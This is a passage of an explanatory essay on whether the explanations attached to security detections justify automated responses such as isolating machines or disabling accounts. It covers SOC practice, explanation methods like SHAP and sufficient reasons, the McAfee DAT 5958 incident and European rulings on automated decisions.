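# When an explanation is enough to justify an automated security action

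## Automated security responses and the explanations attached to detections

Security software watches computers and networks for signs of attack and raises an alarm when it finds them. Increasingly, it also responds by cutting a network connection, taking a machine off the network or locking a user out of an account. A response that nobody approves first is an automated action, and it sometimes happens within two or three minutes.

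Detections often come with an explanation, such as a list of the features that raised a score or a sentence about what looked wrong. This explains why the software flagged something, but it may not be enough to justify taking somebody's machine offline. The difference matters in practice because the software makes mistakes and somebody usually needs the machine.

### One detection, from raw data to response

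Analysts in a security operations centre (SOC) handle security alerts. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes a SOC as people, processes and technology that together monitor an organisation's systems, analyse what they find and respond. The analysts work in three tiers: the first sorts incoming alerts, the second investigates the serious ones, and the third does forensic work and hunts for threats.

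An invented example, used throughout, shows how a detection works. At 02:00 a workstation sends a large volume of data to a destination it has never contacted. Sensors record the transfer's addresses, ports, byte counts and times as raw data. Software condenses these into features, including the volume sent, whether the destination is new, and the hour. A detection model is a learned model that scores events, files, traffic or accounts as malicious or benign. Here it takes the features and returns a verdict, which is a score of 0.97 on a scale from 0 to 1. The score is above the SOC's chosen threshold, say 0.90, so the software raises an alert and attaches an explanation that lists the volume, the new destination and the hour.

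An analyst would then investigate which program sent the data, who controls the destination, and whether anyone changed the machine's configuration that week. On its own, the alert fits either data theft or an off-site backup that an administrator set up the previous afternoon to run at night, when the network is quiet. The possible responses are dropping the flow (the stream of traffic between the workstation and that one destination), isolating the machine, and disabling the user's account.

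SOCs often carry out such responses through a playbook, a prepared sequence of steps that people or software follow for a given type of incident. Palo Alto Networks' *Microsoft Defender For Endpoint* playbook for isolating a machine takes four inputs: the device's identifier, its host name, its network address, and whether the isolation is full (the default) or selective. None of these inputs is a reason for the isolation, so the playbook runs the same way whether the case is strong or weak, and any check of the reasons has to happen before it starts. Somebody also has to write the rules that start the playbook, a job that Hammar (2024) calls error-prone and inefficient in *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems*.

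When the response is automatic, people investigate after the action has been taken. Microsoft gives a timeline for an incident at QNET, a direct-selling company with a small security operations center that uses Microsoft's security suite, Defender. A user opened a malicious file, which ran mshta.exe, a legitimate Windows program that attackers often use to fetch and run their own code. At 09:23:20, two detection engines raised alerts within the same second. By 09:25:02, Defender had correlated the alerts and selected isolation, because malicious code was already running on a single machine that showed no sign of spreading the attack. The playbook started at 09:25:16, and by 09:25:28 the machine was off the network, 128 seconds after the first detection. No analyst acted in that time, and Defender took 102 of those seconds to choose the action. This is a vendor's account of its own product's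 success, which is a reason for caution. The timeline documents the speed of the response, but the harm it prevented is conjecture. Microsoft says isolation prevented lateral movement (the attacker's spread to other machines), among other things, yet it reports no attempt at lateral movement before or after.

The QNET verdict was right. A detection model can be wrong in two ways: a false positive is a benign case that it labels malicious, and a false negative is an attack that it labels benign. How much false positives matter depends on the base rate, the share of all cases that really are attacks, and in security that share is tiny. Ndichu and colleagues cite a measurement from a single large SOC in which about 0.01% of daily alerts had a link to a true attack; the figure comes from Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*

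When attacks are rare, even a model that seems excellent can flag mostly benign alerts. Suppose a model screens a million alerts, of which 100 belong to true attacks. If it catches 99% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it flags 99 true attacks and 9,999 benign alerts. If every flag triggered an automated action, about 99 in 100 of those actions would hit a benign target.

In many of these benign cases, the tool worked correctly. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic studied how 21 security practitioners saw the quality of their tools' alarms, and found that the practitioners attributed most of their supposed false positives to "benign triggers", true alarms with a legitimate cause. The off-site backup would be one, because the transfer did happen, was large and went somewhere new.

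### What the common actions interrupt

The actions differ a good deal in scope, that is, in whether they affect one flow, one machine, one account or many.

| Action | What it interrupts | How staff undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Drop a flow | One connection, and often later connections that match it | Lift the block and repeat the transfer |
| Quarantine a file | The program or document on that machine, and whatever depends on it | Restore the file and restart what stopped |
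| Isolate a machine | Nearly all of its network traffic | Release it from the security console, or wait for a timed release if there is one |
| Disable an account | Everything the user does with that account, on any machine | Re-enable the account |

Even the narrowest action can outlast the event that triggered it. Darktrace, a security vendor whose product monitors network traffic, offers an action that blocks a specific connection and all future connections that match the same criteria. In its example, blocking FTP, an old file-transfer protocol, stops every later outbound connection from the device to port 21. A similar block on the workstation could stop tonight's backup and every later one until somebody noticed. Quarantine acts on the file itself. Red Canary's *Response Actions for Microsoft Defender for Endpoint* describes the action as stopping the file and isolating it on the machine.

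Isolation is much blunter. In Microsoft's version, the machine loses all connections except its link to the required security services. Microsoft also provides a selective mode, in which an organisation can exempt particular processes, addresses or services, for example to keep remote repair tools working.

All of these actions are reversible in principle. Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action* describes how staff can release a device or re-enable an account from a pane in the console. But a device can stay isolated after staff release it, and Red Canary's *Defender for Endpoint Agent Stuck in Isolation* is a troubleshooting guide for that problem. The software on the isolated machine has to contact Microsoft's cloud service before the isolation lifts, and a machine behind a full-tunnel VPN, which sends all traffic through one encrypted channel, can't reach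 that service. If disconnecting the VPN and rebooting both fail, someone has to take a script made for that device to the machine and run it there as an administrator. The guide also warns that isolating a server that runs Hyper-V, Microsoft's software for hosting virtual machines, cuts off every virtual machine on it. A single click or model score can then take down a dozen services. Trend Micro recommends excluding critical machines from certain response actions because those actions could obstruct key operations.

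A disabled account can be re-enabled too easily. Microsoft warns that a script that keeps every active employee's account enabled may switch a disabled account back on during an attack. Reversing an automated action also doesn't make up for the hours a user spent locked out or a backup that didn't run.

### How much already runs without approval

Microsoft's automatic attack disruption, the Defender feature at work in the QNET case, covers most of this list. As of June 2026, Microsoft says it can contain a device by blocking its communication with other devices, isolate a compromised device, disable a user's account, and contain a user. Containing a user is milder than disabling the account, because it blocks use of the account on protected machines but leaves it enabled in the organisation's login service. Isolation, which was still in preview at that date, has a time limit and works on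 workstations.

Administrators assign each group of devices an automation level, and Microsoft recommends Full. Despite its name, the Semi level also lets attack disruption act without manual approval. To keep a group out of automated containment, an administrator has to set it to no automated response, which Microsoft advises against except for a few devices.

Microsoft acknowledges that security teams may hesitate over actions that can disrupt the business. To reassure them, it claims a confidence level of 99% or higher in the precision of its detectors for containment actions, where precision is the share of a detector's hits that turn out to be true. That is far better than the one-in-a-hundred example above, and it's possible because the software correlates many signals before it acts and ignores most single alerts. It would still mean up to one wrong containment in every hundred. The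 figure is also Microsoft's own, and Microsoft sorts true hits from false ones partly with the outputs of its own machine learning. The figure describes how detectors have performed in general and gives no information about the particular machine that has just been disconnected.

Darktrace's product can take actions ranging from blocking a single connection to quarantining a whole device, either fully autonomously or after a human confirms them. Darktrace says many customers start by requiring confirmation and drop that requirement within weeks.

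Surveys give a more cautious picture, though their questions and results differ. In Darktrace's *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), 14% of security professionals say that AI in their SOC can take some remediation actions independently, and 70% say that it acts only with human approval. The share reporting independent action is 18% among chief information security officers and 9% among threat analysts, who are closer to the work. Campus Technology's *AI Attacks Push Organizations Toward Autonomous Cybersecurity Defense* (2026) reports a higher figure, 32%, from a survey by the vendor Kai, but that survey was about fixing known vulnerabilities, and installing a patch carries a different risk from cutting off a machine in use.

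The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, ran two surveys in 2026. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) found that 79% of respondents use AI or machine-learning tools but only 36% have built them into a defined workflow. *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) found 39% using AI for automated incident response, a category that can include responses a person approves. Only 7% of those using AI called their deployment fully autonomous.

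The low figures probably understate how much software acts without human approval. A customer using the Semi setting could truthfully tell a pollster that AI acts with human approval, even though the customer's software isolates laptops on its own.

Oddly, more of Bromiley's respondents trust AI to respond to an incident than to make the finding that the response depends on. Asked where they trust AI decisions without human involvement, 37% chose incident response, 30% chose confirming that a threat is real, and 29% chose behavioural anomaly detection, the category that includes the workstation alert.

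Practitioners say explanations matter to them. In Darktrace's survey, 74% of respondents say they are limiting the autonomy of AI in their SOC until explainability improves, but 89% also say they have good visibility into the reasoning behind AI outputs. If the same people answered both questions, at least 63% gave both answers. Either these respondents overstate their visibility, or they can see the reasoning and still don't find it enough to act on. Darktrace sells autonomous response, so its framing of the questions also deserves some suspicion.

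### The kinds of explanation

The oldest and simplest kind of explanation is the matched rule. Suppose the SOC had written a rule that raises an alert whenever a workstation sends more than 5 gigabytes to a new destination between 22:00 and 06:00. The explanation would then be the rule and the values that satisfied it. This fully explains why the alert was raised, although 5 gigabytes may be a poor threshold.

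A learned model has no such rule to display, so the usual substitute is feature attribution, which gives each input feature a number for its contribution to the verdict. LIME, a widely used method, makes many altered copies of the case (a smaller transfer, a familiar destination, a different hour) and runs the model on each. It then fits a weighted sum of the features to the resulting scores, with the copies most like the original counting most. The weights in that sum are the explanation. They describe the model's behaviour near this one case and may be quite wrong elsewhere.

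SHAP, the other common method, uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. It treats the features as the players, adds them one at a time, records how much each raises the expected score, and averages the results over every possible order. In an invented example with only two features, volume and destination, the expected score is 0.05 when neither is known, 0.35 with volume only, 0.21 with destination only, and 0.97 with both. Volume adds 0.30 if it comes first and 0.76 if it comes second, so its share is the average, 0.53. Destination adds 0.16 or 0.62, so its share is 0.39. The two shares and the starting 0.05 add up to exactly 0.97. Practical versions estimate these averages because the number of possible orders grows very quickly with the number of features.

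A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the case that would have changed the verdict. For the workstation, it might be that if the machine had contacted this destination before, the score would have been 0.41 and there would have been no alert. A program finds such explanations by searching for altered inputs that fall on the other side of the threshold and keeping those closest to the original. There may be several. For example, a smaller transfer to the same new destination might also have passed.

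A prototype is an example that represents a class of cases. The software shows the analyst the stored example most similar to the new case, such as a confirmed data theft, and the analyst compares the two. If the most similar example were another department's first backup, the match would suggest that the new case is harmless.

The newest kind is the written rationale, in which a language model explains a verdict or proposed action in natural language. For the workstation it might read: "Large overnight transfer to an unknown host, consistent with data theft; recommend isolation." Analysts already use such text routinely. In Bromiley's survey, 51% of respondents said their teams use generative AI to explain threats. Unlike a list of three numbers, the rationale includes both a verdict and a recommended action, and it reads smoothly whether or not anything supports the step from one to the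 other.

Explanations of all these kinds also differ in where they come from. Some models are interpretable by construction, meaning a person can see how the model gets from input to verdict by reading the model itself. Nadeem, Vos and colleagues (2022) put linear regression and decision trees in this group in *SoK*, a review of explainable machine learning in security. They class neural networks and random forests (large collections of decision trees whose outputs are combined) as black boxes, which need a post-hoc explanation, computed by a separate method after the verdict. LIME and SHAP are post-hoc methods, and their output needs a separate test of whether it matches what the model did. Nadeem and colleagues point out that even a readable model becomes a black box if its feature names are replaced with integers, since nobody can make sense of a decision tree that splits on "feature 17".

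The systems that now act without human approval are mostly black boxes. Microsoft lists graph models, boosted decision trees, neural networks and small language models among the components of attack disruption, and all of these are black boxes under Nadeem and colleagues' scheme. Any explanation of why such a system scored a particular workstation at 0.97 would have to be post-hoc.

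## Explaining a verdict and justifying an action

The alert on the workstation raises three questions: why the model returned 0.97, whether somebody is stealing data, and whether the software should take the machine off the network. The attached explanation (large volume, new destination, 02:00) addresses only the first. An analyst who finds out that the transfer was a backup can rule out theft without learning why the score was so high. Whether to isolate the machine depends on further facts that aren't in the alert, such as what the machine does at night and whether a milder response would stop the transfer.

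People confuse these questions because the same sentence seems to answer all of them. "Large transfer to an unknown destination at 02:00" describes the model's inputs, but it also sounds like a reason to suspect theft and a reason to cut the connection. It may answer one question well and the others badly.

### Four premises

An argument that starts from the explanation and ends with the action needs four premises:

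1. The explanation reports what determined the verdict.
2. The reasons it gives are enough for that verdict.
3. Those reasons are evidence of an attack.
4. That evidence supports this action, on this target, at this cost.

Premises 1 and 2 are about the model. Premise 3 is about the world. In that premise, "evidence" means a fact that is more probable if there is an attack than if there is none. Premise 4 is about the response. Variants of the workstation example show that each premise can fail on its own.

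For premise 1, suppose the model is a list of learned checks that the software runs in order, stopping at the first match. The first check flags any transfer to one particular hosting provider, and the second flags any large transfer to a new destination at night. The workstation's transfer matches both, so the software stops at the first check. An unreliable post-hoc method instead gives the volume, destination and hour as the reasons for the verdict. This explanation is false, even though those values would have been enough for the verdict. They are also evidence of theft, and isolation is reasonable if someone really is stealing the data. But if an accountant later sends one small invoice to a customer who uses the same provider, the software will isolate the accountant's machine, and nobody who relied on the earlier explanations will have expected it.

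Premise 2 fails when an explanation is true but leaves out too much. In the two-feature version of the example, volume had the larger Shapley share, but the expected score with volume alone was 0.35, below the threshold of 0.90. An explanation that listed only volume would be true, because volume did raise the score. A large transfer is also some evidence of theft, perhaps enough to justify merely dropping one flow while nobody is working. But volume alone doesn't account for the verdict. An administrator who believed it did would expect every large transfer to raise an alarm, and might respond to false alarms by raising the volume limit, even though the alarm also depended on the new destination.

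For premise 3, suppose the explanation is faithful and complete, meaning that volume, destination and hour determined the score and would produce the same score whatever the other features were. That afternoon, however, an administrator moved all 300 of the company's workstations to a new off-site backup service, so they all sent a large volume of data to a new destination that night. These features are no more likely on a machine with a thief than on one without, so they aren't evidence of an attack. Isolating one workstation overnight would have been a proportionate way to stop a theft if there had been any reason to suspect one.

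Premise 4 can fail even when the theft is real and the explanation is entirely correct. If the attacker's program runs under the machine's own system account, disabling the user's account leaves the transfer running and locks the user out of email. Dropping the flow would have stopped the transfer, and isolating the machine would also have stopped any others the attacker tried. The evidence supports either of those actions, but not disabling the account.

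Researchers who evaluate explanations in security have not usually asked this much of them. In *SoK: Modeling Explainability in Security Analytics*, Bhusal, Shin and colleagues (2023) want an explanation to capture the relevant features, approximate the model's prediction, give consistent results and reflect how certain the model is. Their example is a port scan, in which an attacker tries many connections to find services that might let them in. On their account, the model deserves trust if it picks out a high number of short connections with few successful logins, because those features fit both the structure of the attack and what analysts know about it. This is a sensible test of premise 1 and a partial test of premise 3. But a company's own vulnerability scanner also makes many short connections and seldom logs in, so the explanation would match expert knowledge just as well if the scan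 came from the IT department.

### McAfee's update of April 2010

A real case shows that a perfect explanation of a verdict can fall far short of justifying an action. On 21 April 2010, the antivirus company McAfee released virus definition file 5958. Such files contain signatures, which are patterns that antivirus software compares with files on a computer to identify known malware. *McAfee DAT 5958 Issues* (2010), a notice from the US government's computer emergency team, US-CERT, reported that the new definitions flagged svchost.exe as malicious on machines running Windows XP Service Pack 3. That file is a valid part of Windows, which uses it to run background services.

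DShield's *McAfee DAT 5958 Update Issues* reproduces the message that users saw. It named the file and its location, the virus (W32/Wecorl.a), and the versions of the scanning engine and definitions. This is about as good as an explanation of a verdict gets, and Premises 1 and 2 both held. The match is the whole reason for a signature scanner's verdict, so there is no hidden reasoning for a post-hoc method to misreport. Anyone with the same file and definitions could repeat the comparison and get the same result.

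The message also presented the reason for the verdict, a signature match, as a confirmed infection. It said that svchost.exe "contains the W32/Wecorl.a Virus", but the scanner had found only that the file matched a signature meant for that virus.

Krebs on Security (2010) relayed a description of systems stuck in a restart loop or left without networking, and Microsoft traced the restarts to the quarantine of svchost.exe. McAfee put the release at 2 p.m. British time, and within five hours one thread on its support forum had more than 27,000 views. According to DShield, McAfee's tool for distributing definitions within companies appeared to have spread the bad file faster, and administrators couldn't use it to undo the damage because the affected machines had lost their network connection. McAfee issued a patch for the faulty signature and a separate repair tool to restore svchost.exe. In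 instructions reprinted in 6abc's *McAfee issues manual fix*, it warned anyone who saw the detection not to restart the computer before carrying out the repair.

Premise 3 failed because a signature match no longer separated infected machines from clean ones. A match is normally strong evidence, since the code of a particular virus rarely appears in a harmless file. But definitions 5958 matched a file that Windows XP machines normally have. Facts outside the signature suggested that the machines were clean. The file was a genuine Windows component, and the apparent outbreak began on machine after machine just after an update.

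Premise 4 failed separately. Even if W32/Wecorl.a really had infected svchost.exe, quarantining the file would have removed something Windows can't run without, and the machine would still have gone down. An infected system file should be replaced with a clean copy, so quarantine was the wrong response to this target.

McAfee's reasons for putting that pattern in its definitions are reasons to treat a match as a sign of the virus. They belong to premise 3, so leaving them out didn't make the explanation of the verdict incomplete. Including them would have been an improvement because it would have added something other than an explanation of the verdict.

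### An opaque detector with a good record

In a hypothetical opposite case, a workstation starts rewriting documents on a company's shared drive at 100 files a second. A neural network that monitors file activity returns the verdict "ransomware", meaning malware that encrypts files so that the attacker can demand payment for the key. The verdict comes with no explanation, but over the last three months this version of the network returned the same verdict 200 times at companies with similar machines, and independent investigators confirmed 190 of those cases as attacks. If the company waits two minutes for an analyst, it could lose 12,000 files. Isolating the workstation would cut it off from the shared drive, and one employee would lose a few hours of work.

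Nobody can establish premise 1 or 2 here, because both are about an explanation and there isn't one. Isolating the workstation still seems right. The verdict is far more probable during an attack than otherwise, so it counts as evidence even though nobody knows how the network reached it. There remains a 5% chance that the workstation is doing something legitimate, such as encrypting an archive for the legal department. How probable an attack must be before the software acts depends on how much harm each possible mistake would do, and in this case waiting during an attack would do more harm than isolating the workstation unnecessarily.

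The four premises therefore describe one way to justify an action, and a measured record offers another. The record must cover this version of the detector, on machines like this one, against attacks like the current ones, and somebody other than the detector must have determined which verdicts were true. McAfee's update fails the first condition because 5958 was new that morning. The earlier definitions, however reliable, made up a different detector, so their record did not cover the new one.

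### Whether the action needs an explanation at all

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London argues that because medical knowledge is so incomplete, careful measurement of whether a system works deserves more weight than an account of why it works. Doctors have long used treatments without knowing how they worked; they prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain. Other treatments made good sense in theory, but proper trials showed they were useless or harmful. London adds that people should use a system only for the task on which it has been validated.

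The strongest reply, for security, is that attackers study detectors and alter their tools to evade them, whereas the human body doesn't change to defeat aspirin. The company's own network changes too, so last quarter's accuracy may be a poor guide to tonight's. London could rightly answer that a detector facing new conditions is outside its validated task, but somebody has to notice that conditions have changed, and the features behind a verdict are one of the few things that might reveal this. A detector's record is also an average, so one that is right in 95% of cases overall could be right in 99% of cases on laptops and 20% on servers that rewrite thousands of files every night by design. London's argument is convincing for the ransomware case, where the record is recent and specific and a mistake is easy to reverse, but it is much weaker when the record is a single accuracy figure that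 a vendor quotes for all its customers.

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues against using black box models for high-stakes decisions, even with post-hoc explanations. An explanation that agreed with the black box on every input could replace it. Any other explanation is wrong for some inputs, and the user can't tell whether the present case is one of them. Rudin also doubts that a black box adds much accuracy when the data consist of meaningful, structured features. Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts have used to predict reoffending, which predicts about as well as a few readable rules about age, sex and past offences.

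Some evidence from security supports Rudin. Bhusal and colleagues compared nine explanation methods on system logs, malware and manipulated images, and found large disagreements among them over which features mattered. When two methods give incompatible accounts of what determined a verdict, at least one is wrong. The workstation's features are also the kind of data on which she expects a readable model to do well.

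Bhusal and colleagues note, however, that complex deep-learning models often outperform simpler ones on raw data such as system logs, so a SOC that insisted on readable models might miss attacks. A more basic problem is that a readable model settles premises 1 and 2 but not 3 and 4. McAfee's scanner was fully readable and still acted on a faulty signature. Readability did help with the repair, because McAfee could identify that one signature and suppress it with a small patch, whereas nobody can remove a single bad reason from a neural network so neatly. This seems a good argument for readable models where they perform equally well, but it concerns catching and fixing mistakes and doesn't show that any given action was justified.

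Scott Robbins, who works on the ethics of technology, argues in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* (2019) that much of this debate wrongly demands an explanation of the process that led to an action, rather than of the action itself. Whether an action needs explaining depends on its consequences. On this view, blocking one connection for ten minutes may need no explanation, but locking someone out of an account needs one, whether a person or a program did it. The ransomware case fits this view well. The company can fully explain the isolation without describing the inside of the neural network: documents on the shared drive were changing at 100 a second, the detector had been right 19 times out of 20, and every minute of delay was destroying files.

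Robbins raises a dilemma for anyone who wants machine learning to supply the explanation. If people already know which considerations would justify the action, they can write them into an ordinary program and don't need a learned model. If they don't know, they can't judge whether the model's considerations are acceptable. The best answer is that recognising a good reason is easier than listing all the good reasons in advance. An analyst may see at once that a transfer is suspicious because the program behind it arrived in an email attachment ten minutes earlier, even if they had never thought to write a rule for that combination.

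Explaining the action without the process also has limits. In the ransomware case, the SOC could point to independent facts, but in the original workstation case it has little besides the score. An employee who asks why the machine is offline will hear that the model returned 0.97, and the obvious next question is why it did. Unless the SOC has a good record for scores like that one, it will also have to explain the process. Robbins is right that the demand for justification starts with premise 4, but answering it often takes the other three premises.

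Legal scholar Kiel Brennan-Marquez argues that even a superb record of accuracy would not be enough. His article *"Plausible Cause"* (2017) is about the probable cause that American police need for a search. The police must be able to explain why the facts suggest wrongdoing, and a judge must be able to examine that explanation. For a long time, requiring an explanation was also the way to make sure that the police usually searched the right people, so nobody had to ask whether it mattered for its own sake. That question arises when machines can predict accurately without explaining their predictions. Brennan-Marquez would still require an explanation, because it lets a judge hold the official to legal values other than accuracy.

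Accuracy protects innocent people too. If actions with stated reasons are right 80% of the time and an opaque detector is right 99% of the time, insisting on reasons means 200 wrong actions in every thousand instead of 10, and the reasons may do little to console the extra 190 people. Brennan-Marquez doesn't deny that accuracy matters, so he must think some loss of it is worth accepting. That is plausible when police search someone's home. It is hard to believe when a company isolates its own laptop, because the company bears most of the disruption and has agreed to the policy. Taking away an account that somebody needs to earn a living is more like the home search, because the person had no say in the policy and, without a stated reason, has nothing to dispute.

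### What the law requires for the person affected

European data protection law gives that person several rights. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects people from decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Such a decision is lawful only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

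In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025, C-203/22), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered what counts as meaningful information. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated credit assessment found her not creditworthy. The assessor, Dun & Bradstreet, told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting", and gave her a score that indicated very good credit. This explanation must have been incomplete, since the operator had refused her because of a bad assessment. The customer had a real complaint under premise 1.

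The CJEU held that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data to reach the result. The explanation must also be concise and intelligible, and neither a mathematical formula nor a description of every step in the computation meets that standard. An expert in the Austrian proceedings had wanted Dun & Bradstreet to hand over the formula, the value it gave her on each factor and a year of scores calculated by the same rule, so that she could check the company's account. The CJEU suggested that a national court could accept a simpler, counterfactual explanation, which tells the person how far different data would have led to a different result.

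The CJEU reasoned that the right to information exists so that people can give their side and contest the decision. It therefore entitles them to a faithful and understandable account of the verdict. It doesn't require the organisation to show in advance that its reasons are evidence of anything or that its response is proportionate, but the person can dispute both points afterwards.

Security teams will want to keep their detection logic secret, because an attacker who knows it can avoid it. Under the judgment, though, an organisation that claims a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The CJEU's press release on the case, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), states that national law can't impose a general rule denying access whenever a trade secret is at stake.

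The case closest to a security response concerns Uber, which deactivated four drivers' accounts for suspected fraud. The drivers went to court in Amsterdam. Uber argued that software only raised the suspicion, and that employees then investigated and two of them had to agree on the deactivation. De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber* reports that the district court accepted this as meaningful human intervention. On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed that finding for three of the drivers. Fountain Court, a set of barristers' chambers, quotes the appeal court's conclusion that the human reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act".

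The absence of any trace of the review persuaded the appeal court. WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that the court did not even have examples or figures for cases in which Uber's risk team had contacted a driver after a temporary block and based its final decision on the conversation. The fourth driver lost on this point because, as BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* explains, Uber had interviewed that driver in person before the deactivation, which made real human involvement plausible. So having two employees who approve every alert doesn't take a decision out of Article 22, but a single conversation can if it might have changed the employee's mind.

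Uber also argued that details of its anti-fraud process were trade secrets and would help people evade it. The court ruled that this did not justify refusing all disclosure. In *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a commentary on this ruling and two linked ones, Metikoš (2023) reports that the companies had to disclose the factors they had considered and how much weight each carried in aggregate. Uber was slow to comply, and a further ruling in October 2023 ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each additional day (Eurofound, *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*, 2023).

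Temporary blocks can also count, which matters more for security because most automated responses are meant to be temporary. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over automated deactivations. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), an account by the French authority that cooperated on the case, says that the decisions included temporary deactivations for suspected fraud, made without human involvement. They significantly affected drivers because a driver with a blocked account can't take rides or earn money. NDTV Profit's *Uber Faces $966-Million Fine For Suspending Drivers Through Automated Systems* reports that the software looked for signs such as unnecessary detours that raised the fare. Uber disputes the decision and says it will appeal, so a court may still disagree with the authority.

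### Which security actions these rules cover

The tests from these cases also apply to a SOC, although none of the cases involved one. The action must involve a decision about a person based on that person's data, no human can have had a real part in the decision, and it must seriously affect the person. The table shows how those tests apply to common responses. The answers are an interpretation of the rulings above, not settled law.

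| Security action, taken without human review | Do the rules probably apply? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Drop a flow from a server | No | The decision isn't about a person |
| Quarantine a file on an office workstation | Rarely | The effect on the user is usually small |
| Isolate an employee's workstation for an hour | Usually not | The employee loses some working time and keeps the job and the pay |
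| Disable an employee's account for several days | Possibly | It depends on what the employee loses, such as paid shifts |
| Suspend a driver's or seller's account for suspected fraud | Yes | The person can't earn money in the meantime |

The same technical action can have an effect that the law would call significant in one case and not in another, so a SOC can't judge the effect by the name of the response in its playbook. If software disables a salaried employee's account at 02:00 and an analyst restores it by 09:00, the employee has probably lost nothing significant in the legal sense. If it disables the account of a freelancer who takes paid jobs through that account, the freelancer may lose work even if the block is short.

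A response that starts outside the rules can later fall under them. Suppose the workstation alert leads to the machine's isolation, then to a report that the employee stole data, and then to dismissal. The isolation alone was a minor inconvenience, but the dismissal has legal effects. If the manager merely signed what the software produced, the Amsterdam ruling suggests that the signature won't count as human involvement.

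The rules on automated decisions may also apply to outside vendors. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* summarises an earlier CJEU ruling, SCHUFA (2023), under which a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when making or ending a contract with the person. The position of a vendor that sells fraud scores looks very similar if a platform closes accounts more or less automatically on the basis of those scores. The similarity doesn't seem to extend to a vendor whose score leads to the isolation of a laptop, because nobody's contract depends on that score.

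An automated response that falls under Article 22 isn't always unlawful. A platform could argue that blocking accounts during an attack is necessary for its contract with users, or point to a law that authorises the practice. It would then need the safeguards, which in practice means a person with authority to reverse the block and an explanation the user can understand.

The Amsterdam court read Article 15(1)(h) as covering only fully automated decisions, so a user whose case an analyst has properly considered may have no right under it to learn how the detection model worked. Metikoš criticises this reading because an algorithm can play a crucial part in a decision that a person formally makes. He also points out that the Austrian authority granted a request for such information in 2020 even though the decision wasn't fully automated. His objection is fairly strong in a SOC, where the analyst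 who approves an isolation may know nothing about the case except the score and the explanation attached to it.

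## Explanations that guarantee the model's verdict

An analyst who has only a score and an explanation can still ask whether the reasons in the explanation are enough for the verdict, which is premise 2. For some models, a program can prove whether they are. Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, looked for a set of features in a case that guarantees the classifier's decision whatever values the other features take. They called such a set a PI-explanation, and Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, renamed it a sufficient reason. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, reached the same idea through abduction, which is reasoning from a result back to conditions that would produce it, so many later papers call it an abductive explanation.

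### Sufficient reasons

Let x be the case, f(x) the model's verdict on it, and S a set of its features. S is a sufficient reason if it meets two conditions:

1. Every input z that has the same values as x on S gets the same verdict, so f(z) = f(x).
2. No smaller set inside S meets condition 1.

Condition 2 excludes unnecessary features from S, but S may not be the smallest sufficient reason. The same case may have one sufficient reason with two features and another with five.

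A toy version of the workstation model has three yes-or-no features and one rule:

flag = volume is high AND (destination is new OR hour is unusual)

All three features are true of the workstation's transfer. Volume and destination together are a sufficient reason, because the model flags any large transfer to a new destination, whatever the hour. Volume and hour together are also a sufficient reason. Volume alone isn't sufficient, because the model doesn't flag a large transfer to a familiar destination at noon.

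Ignatiev and colleagues find a sufficient reason by elimination. Their program starts with every feature fixed at its actual value, frees one, and uses a solver to check whether any input that still matches the fixed features gets a different verdict. If none does, the feature stays free. Otherwise the program fixes it again. It then does the same for the next feature. Suppose it tries volume, destination and hour in that order. The volume has to stay fixed, because freeing it would allow a small transfer, which the model doesn't flag. The destination can be freed, because the hour is still unusual. The hour then has to stay fixed, because freeing it too would allow a large daytime transfer to a familiar destination. The result is {volume, hour}. If the program had tried the hour before the destination, it would have returned {volume, destination}.

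This arbitrariness can mislead people. An administrator who sees only {volume, hour} may move the backup to noon, and the model will flag it again because the destination is new. Ignatiev and colleagues had the same problem with images of handwritten digits. When their program tried to discard pixels starting from the top left corner, it kept the bottom of the image. They call that result perfectly correct logically, but concede that it gives no reasonable hint of why the network chose the digit.

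Darwiche and Hirth avoid the problem with the complete reason, which joins all the sufficient reasons with "or". For the workstation, it is volume AND (destination OR hour). Volume is necessary, meaning that it appears in every sufficient reason, so changing it alone would change the verdict. Changing only the destination or only the hour would not, but changing both would. *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (2022) derives these minimal sets of changes, which are closely related to counterfactual explanations, from the complete reason. The complete reason can be long because a single decision can have a very large number of sufficient reasons.

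Even a proven sufficient reason doesn't establish premise 1. The earlier model stopped at its hosting-provider check, but {provider} and {volume, destination, hour} are both sufficient reasons for its verdict. A program that returned only the longer one would have been correct about the model's inputs and outputs but would have missed the check the model actually used.

### Reasons that almost always hold

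Exact sufficient reasons are often too long to be much use. Ignatiev and colleagues computed them for small neural networks on 12 standard datasets with 9 to 32 features each. The explanations kept about 60% of the features on average, and some had to keep all of them.

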